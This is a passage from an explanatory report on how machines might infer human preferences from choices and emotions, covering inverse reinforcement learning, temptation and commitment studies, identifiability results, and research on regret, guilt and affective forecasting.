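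Very little of that improvement comes from the weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested a modular model that set every relevant reward to 1 or −1 and fitted only the discount factors. Its error was 29.80 degrees, so estimating how much each person cared about each component reduced the error by about two degrees. The comparison with the non-modular model is also not quite fair, because that model treats every combination of object positions as a separate state and each walk supplies only about 100 data points. It may have done badly for lack of data, whether or not people have separate rewards.

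These numbers are also weak evidence about people's deeper values. The researchers told people what to care about, chose the three modules by hand, and assumed that the walker adds up the modules' values. They acknowledge that a different arbiter might fit better. People gave obstacles some weight even when told only to follow the path, perhaps out of habit from real obstacles, so the method can detect a preference that the instructions didn't ask for. But bumping into a virtual cube has almost no consequences, and a discount factor of 0.936 per step along a path can't be used to predict how much someone discounts an exam a month away.

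### Doughnuts twice, the café once

The walking model treats every departure from the best action as random. But temptation causes errors in a consistent direction, and a learner that treats them as random will conclude that the person wants whatever tempts her.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that includes temptation among the possible explanations for a person's choices. It treats the person's desires, beliefs, discount rate, error rate and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated) as unknown. It starts by giving every combination of these equal probability, then shifts probability towards the combinations that make the observed route more likely.

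Alice heads for the vegetarian café but ends up in the doughnut shop, so the learner infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop. Beth takes a long detour to the café. If a noodle shop on her way is closed, she may instead have been heading there, not knowing it was closed.

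In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three and takes Beth's detour to the café on the other. The learner gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, even though she chose doughnuts more often, because temptation could explain the doughnuts but a preference for doughnuts can't explain the detour. A version of the learner that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The 0.59 depends on the probabilities the learner starts with, and it rises if they make very erratic behaviour less likely.

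Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people who had seen evidence of a preference for the café rated several explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without any background. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the learner's ranking of the explanations was broadly similar. Finally, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the café.

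That is 27 out of 50 people, so the vote would have been tied if two of them had answered differently. The experiment does show that many people don't simply count visits, but it can't show that the inference is correct, because there was no real diner whose preference anyone could check.

More recent work adds further hidden causes. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) asked 1,554 people to interpret everyday stories, such as one about two people who might share a burrito, fetch a knife to cut it, or leave the food truck. Their model subtracts physical effort and social discomfort from the reward, and the discomfort is smaller when the pair are closer. If two close friends leave, they probably weren't very hungry. If two new colleagues leave, they may have been hungry but found sharing awkward. The model captured people's judgements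 across six experiments. A learner with no component for discomfort would attribute the colleagues' departure to a low weight on food.

### Paying for fewer options

Choices about which options to have later are better evidence of inner conflict than choices between those options. A person with consistent preferences has no reason to lock up her own money, so somebody who does probably expects to disagree with herself later.

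Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). A bank offered randomly chosen customers a savings account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% of those offered the account opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. Women who had shown preference reversals in hypothetical questions about money were more likely to open one, which links behaviour in the field to the models of discounting.

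Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a harsher contract in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. That average includes the 89% who declined, so the effect on those who signed must have been much larger.

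The 28% and 11% figures don't reliably show how many people have a conflict, because people who have one may still refuse. A naive smoker may refuse because she thinks she can quit without the contract. A sophisticated smoker who expects to fail even with money at stake would also refuse, since she would only lose her deposit. Acceptance is ambiguous too, because a locked account can protect savings from relatives as well as from oneself.

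Gym memberships provide evidence of naivety. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members on a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Members on the monthly contract, who paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a year. These patterns suggest that members overestimate how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel. A sophisticated member might also choose the flat fee, to make each further visit free, but that explains the longer stays less well.

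None of these studies provides a weight for any desire, but they do show that a learner who infers preferences from attendance or spending alone would miss many people's willingness to give up money or freedom to change their behavior.

### Weights that change over time

The likelihood for the student's 20 evenings does not depend on their order. If she studied for two weeks and then watched the series for six nights, the estimate is still 0.52, which does not describe her in either period.

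In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, published a method for estimating weights that move. It represents each goal as a map that gives every place a reward. One map might reward only the water port in a maze and another only the nest. The reward at place s and time t is

r_t(s) = α₁,t u₁(s) + α₂,t u₂(s) + …,

where u₁ and u₂ are the maps and the α's are their weights at that moment. The maps stay fixed and the weights vary. In this report's terms, each map is a reward component.

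Such a model could fit anything if the weights were free to jump at every step, so the researchers assume that each weight drifts, changing by a small random amount at each step. Using maps also greatly reduces the number of values to estimate. A maze with 127 places, observed for 1,000 seconds, would need 127,000 separate rewards if each place had its own at every second. Two maps and their weights need 2,254 numbers. The method fits the maps with the weights held fixed, then the weights with the maps held fixed, and repeats until neither changes.

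In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, where the researchers knew the right answer, the method recovered the maps and the changing weights from 160 simulated journeys, but not their scale. Doubling a map's values and halving its weight, or any similar rescaling, leaves the reward unchanged. The same problem arises when the student's progress can be scored out of 5 or out of 50.

Ashwood and colleagues then applied the method to 20 mice that had explored a 127-place labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. Half of the mice were thirsty and had a water port in the maze. The method found one map centred on the water and one on home for these mice. For the others it found an "explore" map as well, although the researchers had not specified in advance that mice might enjoy exploring.

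Researchers disagree about whether desires really drift. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning For Interpretable Behavior Representation*, which presents a later method also tested on animal behaviour, concludes that a step function describes changes of goal better than a smooth curve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also uses switches and lets both the rewards and the policy depend on what the animal did earlier, which Ashwood and colleagues' model leaves out. The student's evenings might look much the same whether she slowly loses interest in the exam or decides on Thursday that she has had enough.

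If the weights can change, more explanations fit the same choices. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the rewards can then be ambiguous at every time step. It proposes choosing the explanation with the fewest switches, or one in which the rewards at different times share a few underlying features. Both are reasonable assumptions about the animal, but they don't come from the data.

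Brain recordings offer a partial check on inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of freely exploring mice, then compared them with dopamine recorded in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in learning actions. Rewards inferred by ordinary methods correlated moderately with the dopamine signal. The correlation was highest for a method that estimated a skewed distribution of rewards instead of a single value. This suggests that the inferred rewards correspond to something in the animal. But the recording is a single trace, so it can't confirm how the total reward divides between thirst, safety and curiosity.

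### Several minds behind the same behaviour

All of these methods assume something about how desires lead to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be inferred about preferences without that assumption. They call the link a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of a person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

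Suppose the student watches the series every evening until the last week and then studies. All of these pairs produce exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Overvalues whatever is close | Enjoyment and exam progress are good | She wants to pass but gives in to temptation |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly this, including the last-minute panic |
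| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes every evening and always picks the worst option |
| Follows this routine whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Reverses the sign of every reward, then overvalues whatever is close | Enjoyment and exam progress are bad | She wants to be bored and to fail, and gets it wrong |

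The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed behaviour, as in the fourth row, so every reward is compatible with that behaviour.

Observing the student for longer doesn't help, because all the pairs predict the same behavior. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same result, compares them to two physical theories that make identical predictions. The choice between them still matters for a machine that is supposed to help her. It should encourage her to study under the first row, leave her alone under the second, and make her evenings as dull as possible under the last.

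Armstrong and Mindermann also measure the possible damage by regret, or how much less reward a policy collects than the best policy would. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible. People's behaviour can't rule out that reward, because it doesn't rule out any.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Their result matters because most of the rows look absurd, and scientists routinely reject absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones.

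The bit counts in this example are invented. If the shortest description of the student's behaviour takes 1,000 bits, every pair that explains her behaviour must take roughly that many or more, because a short extra instruction ("run this planner on this reward") turns the pair into the behaviour. The fourth row needs only the behaviour and the words "reward is zero", so it might take 1,020 bits. The first row might take 1,300, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and which express what she wants, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. The last row is the first with two minus signs added, so it takes perhaps 1,310. Under a preference for short programs, the student who wants nothing therefore ranks above the student who procrastinates, and the procrastinator ranks barely above her exact opposite.

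They describe these simplicity results as semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the language. The sensible explanation would be the simplest in a language that abbreviated it to a single symbol, but someone would already need to know that explanation to design the language.

I think the result is about where knowledge of desires comes from and is not a reason to give up on inferring them.

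People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone can't supply. The judges relied on one when they read Beth's detour as an escape from temptation.

### When the bias is known

Even if a machine correctly assumes that a woman discounts hyperbolically and naively, it may be unable to tell what would be good for her.

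Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use an invented example of a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising the next day −16, and the benefits the day after that 30. Going home is worth 0. The woman divides each reward by one plus its delay in days. On the first day the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. On the second day exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. A sophisticated woman would foresee this and not buy the membership. A woman they call resolute would buy it and stick to her original plan to exercise.

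Now take another naive woman, with the same discounting. She enjoys having a membership, which is worth 1 to her. Exercise is worth −1 and its benefits nothing. On the first day, buying and then going home is worth 1, and on the second day exercising is worth −1. Every comparison comes out the same as for the first woman:

| | Wants the benefits | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying, on the first day | 1 | 1 |
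| Value of exercising, on the second day | −1 | −1 |
| Value of going home, on either day | 0 | 0 |
| Best plan with a discount factor of 0.9 | buy and exercise | buy and go home |

The two women behave identically even with softmax errors. With η at 1, each buys 73% of the time and, having bought, exercises 27% of the time. A machine planning patiently on their behalf should send one to the gym and leave the other alone, but it could not work out which is which from any number of observations of this choice.

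Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal situation. In almost any environment where every episode eventually ends, any true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but calls for a different policy under a different kind of discounting. The main exception is when both kinds of discounting shrink a reward by the same proportion over the first step of delay. So the two rewards lead to different policies exactly when a machine tries to correct for someone's impatience instead of copying it.

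The proof concerns behaviour in one fixed environment. A different choice could distinguish the two women. If the benefits of exercise came at once, exercising would be worth 14 to the first woman and still −1 to the second. But the machine would have to identify which experiment to run, and it might be unable to run it.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Perhaps a machine could learn people's biases from data instead of relying on a programmer's guess, which can be badly wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks and starts it a month before the deadline. She still misses the deadline, after several late nights, because she underestimated the work. A machine that could explain her behavior only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she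 enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the planner and the reward can't be learned from behaviour without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues looked for weak ones. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This stops the machine from attributing a different bias to the person in each task, but the machine still can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who pursues the opposite and always fails. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine is given her reward for some of the tasks.

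They tested these on 12 kinds of simulated people, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, who moved around small grids with rewards on seven squares. They either trained a neural network to learn the planner or assumed one, then used the network to infer the rewards. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

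| What the machine assumes about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| She plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| She follows the softmax rule | 79.7% |
| She plans alike in similar tasks, with no further assumption | 2.6% |
| She plans alike in similar tasks and is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| She plans alike in similar tasks, and her rewards are known in some | 89.5% |

The drop to 2.6% is an example of the impossibility theorem in practice. With either extra assumption, learning the bias works better than assuming perfect or softmax planning.

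The advantage has a drawback, because a neural network is an imprecise planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner that assumed optimality scored 98.1%, compared with about 86 or 87% for the learned planners. But the same exact planner scored only 8.7% when the person followed the softmax rule. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the time being, machines need some built-in knowledge of human biases along with the ability to learn. All of their evidence comes from simulations, where results can be checked against the true rewards.

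Each of these assumptions can be wrong about a real student. If she puts off studying every term, a machine that assumes her choices are close to optimal will infer that she likes cramming. If it learns how she plans from tasks where her aim is clear, such as a board game she is trying to win, it has to assume that she plans her evenings the same way. Shah and colleagues themselves expect people to have different biases in different tasks. The machine could also ask her what she wants, or consider how she feels the morning after, but then it needs a further assumption about how her words or feelings relate to her rewards.

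## What do feelings add to the evidence?

Someone who smokes every day and regrets it gives an observer conflicting evidence about what she wants. Her purchases suggest she cares more about nicotine than her health, and her regret suggests the opposite. Most smokers seem to be in this position. In *The Near-Universal Experience of Regret Among Smokers in Four Countries* (2004), Geoffrey Fong and colleagues report that about 90% of the smokers they surveyed would not start smoking if they could do it over again.

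Feelings can reveal a weight that choices hide, because they can respond to a desire the person gave up satisfying. The student studies every night whether her weight on enjoyment is 0.10 or 0.60, but the 3 points of enjoyment she gives up count for 0.3 at the lower weight and 1.8 at the higher one, so she should mind much more at the higher weight. She feels regret when she thinks another choice would have turned out better, relief when she escapes something worse, and satisfaction when she gets something she wanted. She feels guilt when she thinks she broke a standard and was responsible.

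### From a feeling back to a weight

Let r be one possible set of rewards, including the weights, and let the event be what the person chose and what came of it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(r | event, emotion) ∝ P(emotion | r, event) × P(r | event),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is what an observer believes after seeing the event alone. The term before it is the chance that a person with those rewards would feel this way after that event.

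Suppose a machine has just seen the student watch the series. It considers only three weights on enjoyment and starts by treating them as equally likely. Under the softmax rule with η at 1, she would watch on 27% of evenings if her weight were 0.50, 55% if it were 0.65, and 80% if it were 0.80. The next morning she says that she regrets it. The machine also needs a rule for regret, and a simple one is that she is more likely to feel it the further studying was ahead by her own weights:

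P(regret) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(5 − 8w))).

Here κ is how reliably her regret tracks her weights.

| What the machine knows | Chance that w is 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.65 |
| She watched | 17% | 34% | 49% | 0.70 |
| She watched and has no regret (κ = 1) | 7% | 30% | 63% | 0.73 |
| She watched and regrets it (κ = 1) | 33% | 41% | 26% | 0.64 |
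| She watched and regrets it (κ = 2) | 47% | 44% | 9% | 0.59 |

If κ were 0, her regret would be noise and the estimate would stay at 0.70. If κ were 2, the average would drop below the tipping point of 0.625. A machine that planned by the average would then steer her towards studying, even though there would still be a 53% chance that watching was the better choice by her own weights. The machine can't determine the right value of κ from one evening.

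The daily smoker breaks this rule. Let D be how much better not smoking is for her, by her own weights. If smoking and regret both depend only on D and are equally reliable signals of it, a higher D makes regret more likely and smoking less likely, so the two are most probable together when D is zero. After a year of observing both, the machine would wrongly infer that she doesn't care whether she smokes.

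To do better, the model needs something that affects only one of the two signals. Suppose D is 3 and temptation adds 6 to the pull of the cigarette. With both reliabilities at 1, she smokes with probability 95% and regrets it with probability 95%. Now suppose instead that D is −3, so she is better off smoking by her own weights, and that other people's disapproval adds 6 to her regret. Both probabilities are again 95%. An observer therefore can't tell from her choices and regret whether she is better off smoking without already having some idea which of the two is distorted.

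### How well people and machines read emotions

People seem to infer each other's desires and beliefs from emotional reactions quite well. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, varied whether an agent had wanted, expected or caused an outcome, and asked participants to infer its state of mind from its emotional reactions. Participants recovered the agent's desires throughout, but its beliefs were harder to infer. When the agent only observed the outcome, participants' success with beliefs depended on whether they saw its reaction only to what happened or also to what it had expected to happen. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing*, describe several independently built models of such judgements, all of which use Bayesian inference and match people's own judgements.

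*Emotion Prediction as Computation over a Generative Theory of Mind* (2023), by Sean Dae Houlihan and colleagues, uses several reward components to predict emotions. It studies a television game in which two players secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model infers from a player's choice how much he cares about money, fairness and reputation. It then works out how far the result met those preferences and his expectations, and predicts how strongly he will feel each of 20 emotions, including joy, guilt, envy and relief. Its predictions closely matched those of human observers. A version with only monetary preferences did worse. For example, it is hard to explain why a player would feel guilty about stealing the jackpot if he wanted only money. Social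 preferences contributed to the predictions for nearly every emotion.

Success in that experiment meant matching what observers thought the players would feel, which may have differed from what the players felt. Ong and colleagues note that people's everyday theories of emotion differ across cultures, including their ideas of what causes shame. They also point out that models often reduce an emotion to a number or a short list of numbers, which leaves out what the emotion is about. This matters for smokers because the survey question was whether they would start again. Someone who is now dependent could regret starting and still think, correctly or not, that quitting this week isn't worth it.

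Machines can also learn directly from human emotions. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) cites an early experiment in which emotional feedback helped a machine learn a simple task faster, but doubts whether emotions would be a practical source of feedback. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Yuchen Cui and colleagues filmed people's faces as they watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers and hit obstacles, and trained a neural network to link the reactions to the rewards in the task. The network could rank events by reward, improve the taxi's policy from live reactions, and evaluate a robot arm's movements in a new task.

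In the taxi experiment, the viewers' pay depended on how well the taxi did, so the experimenters knew what the viewers were supposed to want. The result shows that facial expressions carry information about a known reward, but when a student enjoys an episode while worrying about her exam, a single expression has to reflect both feelings. Expressions can also mislead. Ehsan Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard found in 2012 that about 90% of people smiled when they were really frustrated, although few did when pretending to be.

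*RLVER* (2025) trains a language model to comfort people, using a simulated user's emotion score as the reward. The model's score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2. But because the user was simulated, the training relied on a program's estimate of how a person would feel. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), Julia Santaniello and colleagues measured blood flow in the prefrontal cortex while people watched or guided a learning agent. The signals were related to how well the agent was doing, which is a first step towards using them as a reward.

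A brain signal may not be clearer than a person's own report. *The Error-Related Negativity Predicts Self-Control Failures in Daily Life* links the error-related negativity, a brain response that occurs just after a mistake, to giving in to temptation. *Longitudinal evidence that Event Related Potential measures of self-regulation do not predict everyday goal pursuit* reaches the opposite conclusion about signals of this type. *The association between the error-related negativity and self-control* finds that the relationship depends on how impulsive and compulsive the person is.

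### What does an emotion measure?

The rule for regret assumed that the feeling tracks the student's weights. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, argues that emotions are instead manifestations of the temporal-difference error, which is how much better or worse things turned out than the agent expected:

error = r + γQ(next) − Q(now).

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, Q(next) is the value of the next action, and Q(now) is the value the agent expected from the action it just took. Joy is a positive error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are the same errors, produced by imagining the future. Guilt lowers the motivation to repeat an action that hurt someone. In Broekens's account, guilt is often a response to the other person's anger, which signals that the action made things worse for them.

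An error is different from a reward. If the student expects a terrible evening and gets one, the error is zero, however bad the evening was.

There is good evidence that happiness works somewhat like this. In *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being* (2014), Robb Rutledge and colleagues had people choose between sure amounts of money and gambles, and rate their happiness every few rounds. The ratings depended on recent expectations and how results compared with them, not on how much people had earned so far. The finding held among 18,420 people who played a version on their phones. Winning £10 on a coin toss between £10 and nothing beats the expected £5, but receiving a sure £10 only matches what was expected. A machine that used happiness as the reward would therefore tend to undervalue anything that is reliably good.

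Appraisal theories instead treat an emotion as an evaluation of an event against what the person cares about. Moerland and colleagues list some of the usual questions: is the event new, is it relevant to her goals, does it help or hinder them, and can she cope with it? Guilt also requires her to think that she caused the problem and broke a norm. Broekens believes that most appraisals have a counterpart in reinforcement learning, but not those about agency and norms, which guilt depends on most.

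Fading guilt means different things under the two theories. Suppose the student watches the series four nights in a row and feels less guilty each time. She first expects an evening of watching to be worth 6 overall, but each one turns out to be worth 2. If her expectation moves halfway towards the result each time, the errors are −4, −2, −1 and −0.5. On Broekens's account, her guilt could shrink with these errors even if her weight on the exam never changed. On an appraisal account, her guilt should stay about the same while she still cares about the exam and holds herself responsible, so fading guilt suggests that one of those has changed. A machine that lowered its estimate of her concern for the exam might be right on the appraisal account but would be wrong on Broekens's.

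The error theory has trouble explaining why someone who has smoked for twenty years may still regret a cigarette, since she knows how it will leave her feeling. Broekens counts thoughts as events and argues that dwelling on something bad produces real errors each time, so he could reply that a smoker who often imagines getting ill keeps generating new ones. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone also measures how often she thinks about illness. Appraisal seems to me the simpler explanation for persistent guilt.

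Emotions may also change the desires that an observer is trying to infer from them. *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2022) presents a model, fitted to 15 people, in which beliefs, alone or together with goals and preferences, trigger emotions. Those emotions can then produce new goals that go against a person's general preferences. If the student is upset about falling behind and watches another episode to feel better, her mood is a cause of the choice as well as a result of it.

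### A week of temptations

The most direct evidence about inner conflict comes from asking people about it as it happens. For *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) studied 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, mostly students, with an average age of 25. Each participant was given a device that signalled seven times a day for a week. At each signal, they reported whether they had a desire or had just had one, how strong it was, how much it conflicted with their other goals, whether they tried to resist it, and whether they acted on it.

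Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink. About 53% of the desires didn't conflict with any other goal, and 9% conflicted strongly with one. People acted on 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17% of those they tried to resist. The researchers didn't decide who would resist, so some of that gap may have other causes. Resistance worked less well against stronger desires.

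The strength of a desire was uncorrelated with how much it conflicted with other goals (the correlation was 0.0003). So asking people about both gives two separate pieces of information, whereas a choice shows only whether they acted on the desire. But neither answer measures how much weight the desire or the opposing goals carry in that choice. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, based on the same reports, finds that desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, despite their reputation as addictive. A learner that used reported strength as the weight on nicotine might fail to predict a person's next cigarette.

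It matters which conflicts researchers ask about. *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* analyses 41,461 reports. People had trouble starting something in 17.6% of them and trouble resisting a temptation in 7.1%. Studying was the most common thing they struggled to start. The student may not find the series very tempting, and may mainly dislike opening her textbook.

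The Würzburg participants also reported their emotions, and the results are a problem for anyone who takes regret as a sign that the person chose wrongly. Giving in to a temptation brought much less happiness than acting on a desire that conflicted with nothing, and guilt, regret and reduced pride could statistically account for the difference. But resisting did not spare people regret:

| What the person did | Average regret |
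|---|---|
| Acted on a desire that conflicted with nothing | 0.17 |
| Did not act on a desire that conflicted with nothing | 0.76 |
| Gave in to a temptation | 0.87 |
| Did not give in to a temptation | 0.96 |

The last two figures are too close to tell apart. Regret seems to follow whichever desire goes unmet. A machine that asked the student how she felt only after she had watched the series would find regret and conclude that she should study more. It should also ask her how she feels after she studies. If regret measures the weighted reward she gave up, equal regret after both kinds of evening would imply a weight of 0.625 on enjoyment, because at that weight losing 3 points of enjoyment matters as much as losing 5 points of progress.

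Some of the bad feeling may come from the conflict itself. Across five studies of food choices, Becker, Jostmann and colleagues (2019), in *Spoiling the Pleasure of Success*, found that people who felt more conflict while deciding felt worse about their choice, whether it was healthy or unhealthy. This fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which resisting temptation itself makes a person worse off, so someone who feels low after choosing the salad may still have chosen what she prefers. A lack of conflict is also hard to interpret. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, review evidence that people with high self-control aren't necessarily better at resisting desires but report fewer conflicts between their desires and goals. A student who never feels torn about the series may have cancelled her subscription because she cares so much about her exam.

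People may even regret opposite choices depending on when they are asked. *Repenting Hyperopia* reports that people increasingly regret having chosen work over pleasure as time passes, because their "indulgence guilt" fades. So the student may regret watching the series the next morning, but ten years later regret the evenings she spent revising. The machine would infer a higher weight on progress from the first regret and a lower one from the second.

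### Wanting, liking and remembering

Even an accurate report of pleasure may not match what drives a choice. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, which is close to appetite or craving, from liking, the pleasure of having something. His experiments with rats showed that one can occur without the other. Rats with almost no dopamine stopped seeking food and would starve without help, yet their faces still showed normal pleasure when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. In another experiment, rats that normally disliked very salty water began to want it when their bodies lacked salt, before tasting it in that state and finding that they now liked it.

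If something similar is true of the smoker, her smoking shows what she wants, and her feelings while she smokes show what she likes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) tentatively suggests that machines should prioritize liking, since wanting without liking looks more like a compulsion than a value. It defines human values as concepts that a person has come to associate with reward and now values for their own sake. The brain may store part of that value as affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with a thought. Affect can spread from one concept to another. For example, someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any conversation that might lead to an invitation. To learn what a person values, a machine would first find out what she experiences as rewarding and then map how she feels about different ideas.

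This account suggests a way to describe the smoker without contradiction. She has good feelings about a cigarette and bad feelings about being a smoker, and a modeller could make each a reward component. But the account doesn't determine how much each should count. Sotala acknowledges that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions. A focus on liking may also give too little weight to long-term goals. The student might enjoy almost nothing about revision and feel good for only a day or two after passing, but still care a great deal about passing.

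If the machine asks her to predict her feelings, her answer may also be unreliable. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert's review of the research, *Affective Forecasting* (2003), concluded that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. In *Looking Forward to Looking Backward* (2004), Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues asked some subway passengers how much regret they would feel if they just missed a train or missed it by several minutes, and compared their answers with those of people who had really missed one. Passengers overestimated how much worse a near miss would feel, apparently because they didn't realize how good they would be at avoiding self-blame. So if the machine asks her whether she would regret watching tonight, she may predict more regret than she will feel in the morning.

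Asking people about their feelings afterwards introduces errors of memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by its worst moment and its end, giving little weight to its length. Similarly, a good final scene could make the student remember a dull evening of television fondly.

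This experiment also shows a problem with using choices as evidence. People chose which trial to repeat based on their memories, so a machine that followed their choices would have given them more pain. Reports made in the moment, like those from Würzburg, avoid errors of both prediction and memory. But a student can't report tonight how she will feel about an exam result next month. It therefore makes sense to use momentary reports as evidence about enjoyment, and other sources, such as her plans and commitments, as evidence about the exam.

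### When a feeling should count for less

A feeling should count for less than a choice when the observer has reason to think that κ is low. Predicted regret usually deserves a lower κ than regret the person actually feels. Regret that follows bad luck also deserves a lower κ, since a student who studied sensibly and then caught flu on the day of the exam may regret her decisions without having made a bad one. The machine also learns little about the balance between two desires if the person feels equal regret whichever one she acts on. By contrast, a choice deserves less trust when the person made it out of habit or craving and doesn't enjoy the result.

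Guilt is the hardest case, because people learn some of it from others. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that culture shapes moral intuitions, partly through the friends people have between about 9 and 15. If Broekens is right that guilt often starts with another person's anger, the guilt may reflect what that person wanted. The student might feel guilty about resting on a Sunday only because her parents never rested on Sundays. A machine that learned from her guilt would then overestimate how much she cares about the exam.

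People learn most of their values from others, including values they would never want to lose. On Sotala's account, a value can become someone's own even after its original source has gone. So where the guilt came from can't settle whether it reflects her own values. It would help to know whether she still feels it when nobody else will find out, whether it survives a discussion of why resting might be wrong, and whether she would get rid of it if she could. If she would, the machine has good reason to lower κ for her guilt about Sundays, but not necessarily for her guilt about skipping revision, which she may think she deserves.

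## How can several rewards be turned into one decision?

Suppose a machine has worked out how much enjoyment and exam progress each option would give the student. It still needs a rule for choosing between the options, and so does a psychological model of how she chooses for herself. The usual rule is to weight the scores and add them up. An old theorem shows that a consistent agent can hardly avoid this rule, but some sensible choices can't result from any weighted sum.

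### Harsanyi's argument for the weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group should combine its members' preferences. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) restates Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning and notes that the preferences can also be one person's competing interests.

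Harsanyi assumed that every component, and the overall preference too, follows the rules of expected utility. An agent that follows them values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, with each outcome counted according to its probability. He also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that if two options are equally good on every component, they are equally good overall. It follows that the overall value of any option is

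V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …,

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the component values, c is a constant, and the weights are the same in every state and for every policy.

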